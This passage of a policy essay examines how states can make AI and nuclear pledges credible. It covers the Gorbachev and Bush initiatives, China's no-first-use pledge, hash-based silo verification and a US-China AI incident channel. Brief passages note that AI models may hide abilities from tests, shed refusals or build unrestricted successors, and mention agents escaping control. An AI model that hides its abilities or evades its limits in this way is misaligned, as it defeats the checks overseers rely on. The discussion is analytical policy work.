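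This weakens the inference from a development pledge in particular. If half of the aggressive states in the original example could not build the forbidden system, they would lose nothing by promising not to, so 60 per cent of them would pledge, as restrained states do. Only 20 per cent of the capable aggressive states would pledge. The pledge would then raise the rival's estimate that the state is restrained to 60 per cent instead of 75. A quiet year would raise it only to 62 per cent, because most of the aggressive states that pledged could not have broken the pledge.

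A country without large data centres gives up very little by promising never to train a record-sized model. A rival should take the same promise more seriously from a country that could start the training run next month. The rival should also reassess an old promise when the state's abilities change. A pledge that required no sacrifice in 2026 may require a large one once the state has the chips, and only then can a rival learn much about the state's intentions from seeing it keep the pledge.

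### Gorbachev's 1985 moratorium

The Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing is a good test of these ideas because the pledge was clear and foreigners could check it. Bidgood and Revill recount that Gorbachev renewed it several times and kept it for about 19 months, until a US test in February 1987. The United States carried out more than 20 tests in that time.

President Ronald Reagan regarded the moratorium as largely propaganda. In August 1985 he told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests; they don't have any more to do". Some American officials believed that the Soviet Union had carried out unusually many tests just before it stopped. In Bayesian terms, Reagan thought an aggressive Soviet Union would have made the same promise, so he did not see the promise as evidence of Soviet intentions.

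He had some grounds for thinking so. The United States had been modernising its nuclear forces since 1981, whereas Soviet modernisation had slowed, so a joint halt would have hurt the United States more. Some of his officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to hold back the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme. A Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit gives that suspicion some support, because it described how limits on testing could restrict American work on space weapons. But Gorbachev also wanted to revive arms negotiations.

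The moratorium was also easy to end. Nikita Khrushchev, an earlier Soviet leader, had begun one in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later. According to Jack Matlock, later the American ambassador in Moscow, many in the administration were determined "never to be taken in again" and distrusted any test moratorium without provisions for verification.

Gorbachev made matters worse by announcing the moratorium publicly on 29 July, one day after writing to Reagan privately. Matlock called this "typical Soviet procedure when no agreement is expected". The Americans also rushed, inviting Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada, and the Soviet news agency TASS dismissed the offer as a distraction.

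Gorbachev's moratorium became a greater sacrifice the longer he kept it. If the Soviet Union really had finished its tests in July 1985, it gave up little in the first few months. By early 1987 it had passed up 19 months of testing while the United States continued. Bidgood and Revill cite the political scientist Alan Collins, who argues that this persistence began to break down Western distrust. Other scholars found that it improved the Soviet image among the American public, allied governments and a few of Reagan's officials. The moratorium also helped revive talks on testing. In 1988 the two countries carried out a joint verification experiment, and in 1990 they ratified two older treaties that limited nuclear explosions.

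### The 1991 Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took bombers off alert and cancelled several missile programmes. He would do this whether or not the Soviet Union responded, but he invited it to take similar steps. Gorbachev answered on 5 October with a long list of his own measures. The following January, Bush and Boris Yeltsin, who by then led Russia, added more.

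If a pledge were only as convincing as the sacrifice it required, Bush's offer should not have been very convincing. The US Navy already wanted to get rid of some of the weapons, and Bush's national security adviser privately called one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program". Bush was under pressure to cut the budget deficit. He also worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal after a failed coup in August, and hoped Moscow would secure its own weapons. A state with hostile intentions might have had most of the same reasons to make the offer.

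Gorbachev nevertheless took the offer seriously, although many of his senior officials needed persuading. Bidgood and Revill give several possible reasons, and think that all of them probably contributed, but cannot say which mattered most. The two leaders had worked together for years, and their countries had cooperated against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and signed a major arms treaty in July. Bush sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before going on television. The cuts were large. The Soviet Union also needed the money, and one official estimated that its own cuts would save 11 billion roubles.

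Bayes' rule helps to explain why earlier trust matters. If a restrained state is three times as likely as an unrestrained one to send a signal, a rival that was 20 per cent sure of the state's restraint should become 43 per cent sure after seeing it, while one that was 80 per cent sure should become 92 per cent sure. A suspicious government will probably also see the signal as weaker evidence, as Reagan did. Bidgood and Revill conclude that a fair amount of trust must already exist for rivals to read such signals correctly. This limits what unilateral pledges can do, because the states that most need reassurance are usually those with little trust in each other.

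Gorbachev's list in October 1991 included another unilateral moratorium on nuclear tests, this time for one year. A similar moratorium had failed to win over the Americans in 1985, but this one prompted members of both parties in Congress to propose a halt to American testing, which became law in October 1992. The promise was much the same, but the relationship between the two countries had changed, and the United States had largely finished its military build-up.

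The two cases also show how far evidence of compliance can differ from evidence of intentions. In 1985 foreigners could listen for Soviet tests, but Reagan did not trust Soviet motives. In 1991 the leaders trusted each other's motives much more, but outsiders were less sure that Moscow had kept its promise about ships.

Bidgood and Revill advise states that want a rival to reciprocate to choose measures that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse. The 1985 case supports this advice, since the moratorium seemed to require little sacrifice at first and Gorbachev could have ended it at any time. The 1991 case supports the advice about reversibility more than the advice about sacrifice. A government can resume testing much more easily than it can replace weapons it has destroyed, but Bush did not value many of those weapons highly. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 also gave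 up little of military value, and the Soviet Union secretly built up its own programme anyway. Bidgood and Revill are wary of generalising because they have only three American and Soviet initiatives to compare.

They also recommend making such offers when both sides are at a similar stage of modernisation, preferably after their build-ups have levelled off. This is discouraging for AI because the leading countries are still adding computing capacity quickly. A state that proposed a freeze just after training its best model would invite the same complaint Reagan made, that the side proposing the freeze had already finished its tests. If it proposed one while behind, its rival might conclude that it only wanted time to catch up.

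## Backing a use pledge with limits that others can see

A state can back a use pledge by limiting the equipment it would need to break the pledge. For example, it can promise not to use a weapon first and keep its forces in a condition that makes a first strike slow to prepare. Other states cannot observe its leaders' intentions, but they may notice the preparations. Breaking the pledge then takes hours or days instead of minutes, which gives rivals some time to respond.

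### China's no-first-use pledge

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons at any time or under any circumstances, and it has repeated the promise ever since. The pledge sets no limit on how many weapons China may build. China has kept the pledge for more than 60 years, but this is weak evidence that it would keep it in a major war, because it has probably never had a strong reason to strike first.

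For decades, China's nuclear forces made its no-first-use pledge easier to believe. China had too few warheads to destroy the American or Soviet arsenal, and Western analysts believe it stored most of them apart from its missiles. Its early long-range missiles also used liquid fuel. To strike first, China would have had to move warheads from storage to the missile bases, attach them and fuel the missiles. Foreign intelligence services might have noticed some of this hours or days before a launch.

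China never promised to keep its forces this way. It says it holds only the minimum its security requires, but it has not named a number or promised to store warheads separately. It could therefore give up much of what made the pledge reassuring without breaking its word.

China's nuclear forces have since changed. By the US Defense Department's estimates, its stockpile grew from the low 200s of warheads in 2020 to the low 600s in 2024. Patton and Podvig cite estimates from 2025 that China had recently built about 350 missile silos and loaded only about 30. In December 2025 the Defense Department estimated that more than 100 were loaded. The new missiles use solid fuel, so crews can launch them within minutes if they already carry warheads. The department also thinks China is preparing to be able to launch on warning of an attack, before the enemy's missiles land.

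Sceptics think China is giving itself the option of striking first. They add that launching on warning could break the pledge by accident, since China might fire first on a false alarm, believing it was retaliating. Defenders reply that American missile defences and precise conventional weapons have made a small force too vulnerable. A country that expects to lose its missiles in a surprise attack may feel pressure to use them early, so a force that can survive one makes the pledge easier to keep. Defenders also point out that the United States has several times as many warheads, some of them on submarines that China could not reliably find.

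The silos don't settle this argument, because China would want many of the same missiles for retaliation as for a first strike. The sceptics have a stronger case about warning time, which holds whatever China intends. If the missiles already carry warheads, rivals may have only minutes of warning. They might once have had days, because they could have noticed warheads leaving storage.

### Demonstrative verification

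China could restore some of that warning without a treaty. Under Patton and Podvig's demonstrative verification, a state makes a precise promise and publishes a protocol for proving that it keeps it. The proof relies on evidence that anyone can collect, such as commercial satellite images. Rivals don't have to take part, so they can't block the process by refusing.

In their main example, a state has 300 silos and promises to load no more than 100. It proceeds as follows:

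1. It publishes the location of every silo.
2. It draws up a secret list of 200 empty silos and publishes a hash of each entry. A hash is a code calculated from a text. Nobody can practically work out the text from the code, but anyone who later sees the text can confirm that it matches.
3. Every six months it uses a public source of random numbers, such as the EuroMillions lottery, to pick two entries. It reveals which silos they are and picks one of them at random.
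4. A day later it opens that silo while satellites pass overhead.

The hashes prevent the state from changing its list after the draw. Rivals learn almost nothing about the other silos, and the state does not have to reveal how many missiles it has deployed, as long as the number is at most 100.

Suppose the state secretly loads 150 silos. Fifty of the silos on its list then hold missiles, so each draw has a 25 per cent chance of exposing the breach. The cumulative chance reaches 68 per cent after four demonstrations and 90 per cent after eight. The state could avoid this risk by removing 50 missiles before each draw and putting them back afterwards. Patton and Podvig think others would probably notice, because this would take 100 loading and unloading operations every six months.

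A cheating state could do better by listing 50 empty silos twice and leaving the extra loaded ones off the list. Patton and Podvig have the state draw two entries at a time to guard against duplicates, but each draw would have only about one chance in 400 of picking the same silo twice. Revealing 20 entries at a time would raise the chance to nearly 40 per cent, but it would also tell an enemy about 20 silos that it doesn't need to attack.

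Leaving less than a day between the draw and the demonstration would also be safer. Patton and Podvig say a day is too short for the state to empty a silo after the draw, but they also estimate that crews would need at least several hours to remove the warheads and several more to remove the missile, which might fit into a day. Even a perfect demonstration would not cover undeclared silos, mobile launchers or submarines.

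Another of their proposals is closer to China's old practice of separate storage. A state would put barriers, such as metal containers or radar reflectors, outside its warhead stores, and satellites would confirm that the barriers were still in place. If the state removed them during a crisis, rivals would learn that it might be preparing its weapons, but not whether it planned to use them first.

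The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes similar checks for the United States and Russia, whose last treaty limiting deployed strategic weapons expired in February 2026. Each country would open silo doors and uncover its missiles' re-entry vehicles, which normally carry the warheads, while the other's satellites passed overhead. Satellite images would not distinguish real warheads from decoys, but the number of re-entry vehicles visible would be an upper limit on the number of warheads on those missiles.

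### A declared AI data centre

Patton and Podvig apply their method to missiles, stored warheads and spacecraft, but a state could try something similar with a data centre. A silo demonstration works because crews need hours to move a missile, but an operator can start a training run in seconds, so the state would have to choose the limit carefully. Images of motionless cooling fans, for example, would show only that the site was idle when the satellite passed.

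A limit on equipment would be more useful. Suppose a state puts up several large buildings and promises to leave some of them without cooling equipment or a grid connection. Satellites can photograph every roof, so nobody would need to choose buildings at random to check. If the state broke its promise, it would probably need weeks or months to install the equipment, and outsiders could see some of the work.

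A pledge to limit computing power would be a development pledge, but it could support a use pledge. A promise not to use thousands of AI agents for cyberattacks would be easier to believe if the state visibly lacked the computing power to run them. Countries with large commercial AI industries could not offer this reassurance, because their companies need the same computers.

A state could also publish a daily hash of the logs from a data centre or a warship's combat system. If a rival later accused the ship of firing without human approval, the state could release the relevant log, and anyone could use the hash to confirm that the log hadn't changed since the hash was published. But the log might have been false from the start, and the state could still refuse to release it.

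None of this would show what a declared data centre was computing, or rule out undeclared sites, chips rented abroad or copied models. A state could publish the kind of power readings that Kimpson and colleagues used in simulations to detect training, but rivals would have to trust a meter that the state controlled.

Rivals can sometimes trust a state's promise because the state has little reason to break it. Russia still operates the plants that once made highly enriched uranium for its weapons, yet Patton and Podvig are fairly confident that it has stopped making more, because it already has a large military stock. This kind of reassurance is weaker for AI, because a state that already has a powerful model may still want a better one, particularly if its rivals are improving theirs.

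### Limits built into AI systems

A state could limit its AI systems as well as its buildings. Patell and Guest call a step a "foreclosure guarantee" if it would make it very difficult or impossible for a state to threaten other countries' survival, even if it wanted to. Such a guarantee would still protect rivals after a change of government. Patell and Guest discuss it for the United States, but any state with advanced AI would face much the same problems.

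The state could build systems that lack certain abilities, such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Patell and Guest warn that these abilities may appear on their own as systems become more capable in general, so developers would have to remove or suppress them. A rival would find it hard to check that they had succeeded. A test can show that a model has an ability, but failing the test doesn't prove that the ability is absent, because the model may be hiding it or may need better instructions. The limit might also be easy to reverse. A little further training might restore an ability that developers had only suppressed. Adding the ability would probably take more work if they had left the relevant material out of the original training, but the state could do that work in private.

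Alternatively, the state could keep the abilities and train its systems to refuse certain requests. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. A rival could read a published specification but could not tell whether a secret military version of the AI followed it. Users also often find ways around refusals. Anyone who holds the model's weights can easily remove the refusals, so the state would have to prove both that it had trained the model to refuse and that nobody had changed the model since. Patell and Guest still see some value in the specification as a signal, especially if the state makes it hard to amend.

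Hardware could enforce limits more firmly. Patell and Guest discuss "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms attached to AI chips that could stop them from running systems with forbidden abilities. The technology may take several more years to develop. If it worked, a state would have to tamper with the chips or replace them to get around the limits, which would be harder than retraining a model. A rival would need to examine the chips and confirm that the state had no others. A state that makes its own chips could produce some without the mechanism, so the rival would again have to search for secret data centres.

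Whichever of these guarantees a state offers, its rival would also have to rule out hidden systems. Even known systems would be hard to check, because the state will not want to reveal how it builds its best AI.

Even a guarantee that worked could fail indirectly. An AI that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons, and blocking all such research would prevent much useful work. An AI might also help build a successor without the limit. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to pass its guarantee on to the next, but they note that this would be very difficult and could be dangerous. Developers may need to correct a system's goals, and a system that locks in its principles could lock in bad ones.

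They conclude that no single measure is likely to be enough, but that several together might reassure a rival. But a frightened rival would probably ask for much more access than the state wanted to give.

### What monitoring gives away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this problem helps explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of a rival's activities to know that the rival is complying, but the same access can expose weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would satisfy one side without endangering the other.

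In *Proving the Negative*, an article on the security website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) applies their argument to AI. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size and let monitors check it. This is less restrictive than a ceiling, because neither country has to stop training. Even so, monitors might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily the operator uses them and what they are used for. From this, monitors could learn how quickly the other country can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are and which sites serve its armed forces.

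Drawing on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, Daley argues that a large AI data centre is as conspicuous as a missile silo but, like a biological fermenter, can do permitted and forbidden work with the same equipment. Inspectors who came to check one training run might therefore learn about everything else on the site.

He also argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. AI that helps find hidden training runs can also extract secrets from seemingly harmless data. For instance, a series of compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports until it had better tools to analyse them. A government that fears this will share less data, so its rival will be less certain that the government is complying and will demand more.

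The history of nuclear test bans supports part of this argument. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban, and the United States wanted seven. The right number depended partly on how much uncertainty each government would accept, which science alone could not determine. Later that year both countries signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspection.

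A common reply is that technology can reduce the exposure. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, chips could use such methods to show that a training run stayed below a limit while keeping the model, data and code secret. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced the information leaked in six narrow verification tasks. He wants monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected state check what the monitors collected and kept.

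That would be a real improvement for declared training runs, but Daley acknowledges that nobody has shown it could work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. A cryptographic proof covers only the chips that produce it, so it cannot rule out a secret data centre. It also cannot stop an intelligence agency from combining the result with satellite images, job advertisements and intercepted messages.

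Checking a military use pledge could expose even more. To prove that a person approved every strike, an army might have to reveal its command logs, which would show how quickly its officers react and which communication links they depend on. An enemy could use that information to decide what to jam.

### Why states make use pledges more readily

States mostly avoid this problem by making use pledges without offering to prove that they keep them. Such a pledge lets a government keep its models, data centres and secrets, and vague wording lets the government decide later what the pledge requires. The November understanding on military decisions, reported by AsiaOne, did not require either country to give up any AI system or admit an inspector.

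A development pledge can restrict companies as well as armies, often from the first day. The state making it may also have to choose between opening its laboratories and making a promise that other states don't believe. If they don't believe it, they have little reason to make a similar one, so the state could slow its own progress and get very little for it.

The leading country may also hesitate because, as Daley points out, if a large lead in AI could become decisive, the leader would not want to give its rival warning. The Trump administration has been wary of limits for related reasons. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump resisted calls to slow AI development because he thought a slowdown would help China catch up. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, welcomed dialogue with other countries but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according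 to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

Governments sometimes accept limits on what they build. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention after negotiators had removed its provisions for verification, and American and Soviet leaders limited missiles that each side could count by satellite. Governments seem to resist the combination of a real sacrifice and intrusive checks more than they resist limits on development as such. A state that wants to strengthen a use pledge while giving up as little as possible should probably look for limits that others can check from outside, such as leaving a building without cooling, before it considers opening its computers to inspectors.

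### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

A government that suspects a breach may first want to ask the other side what happened. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on two arrangements that could help. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) described the same two commitments from the White House's account, so both governments had publicly confirmed them.

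The plan grew out of economic talks. On 20 September Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", Sedensky reports. China's commerce ministry called the discussion the countries' first dialogue on AI and said it took place under their existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

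The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum could matter at least as much as the AI channel if a suspected breach involved weapons.

A fast communication channel would be most useful when something went wrong by accident. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese experts warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to judge whether the other government had attacked. Lawfare gives the example of an American autonomous system that malfunctions in the South China Sea. The US military could tell its Chinese counterpart about the malfunction, which could stop China from retaliating for something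 nobody had ordered.

The channel could also save time when an alarm is ambiguous. If getting an answer through diplomats would take a week, a direct line might reduce that to an hour, giving the government nearly a week more to collect evidence or prepare a response. This would help most when a breach develops slowly enough for the answer to affect what happens next.

It is uncertain how well this would work because the governments have published few details. Stan notes that the White House did not define an incident. Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) reports that on 3 October, a week after the announcement, Bessent was still talking about a notification process he planned to propose. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff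 the channel or what should happen after an alert.

Bessent describes the channel as a way for a government to report serious incidents involving its own AI models. Brown reports that the earlier talks covered AI agents that escape control and private groups that use AI for cyber or biological attacks. Both governments have an interest in hearing about such dangers. A government that deliberately broke a pledge would have no similar reason to report itself, and it might use the channel to pass off an attack as a malfunction.

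A suspicious government could presumably use the channel to ask a question, but neither side has publicly promised to answer, preserve its logs or admit investigators. The 2015 agreement on cyber theft went further, because both governments agreed to respond to requests for help in dealing with malicious cyber activity. When the United States suspected the radar at Krasnoyarsk, it could take its complaint to a commission and cite a treaty that limited where such radars could be.

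Regular meetings might fill some of these gaps. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They think such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. Officials could use the meetings to agree on which events require a message, how soon the other side must reply and which records it must keep.
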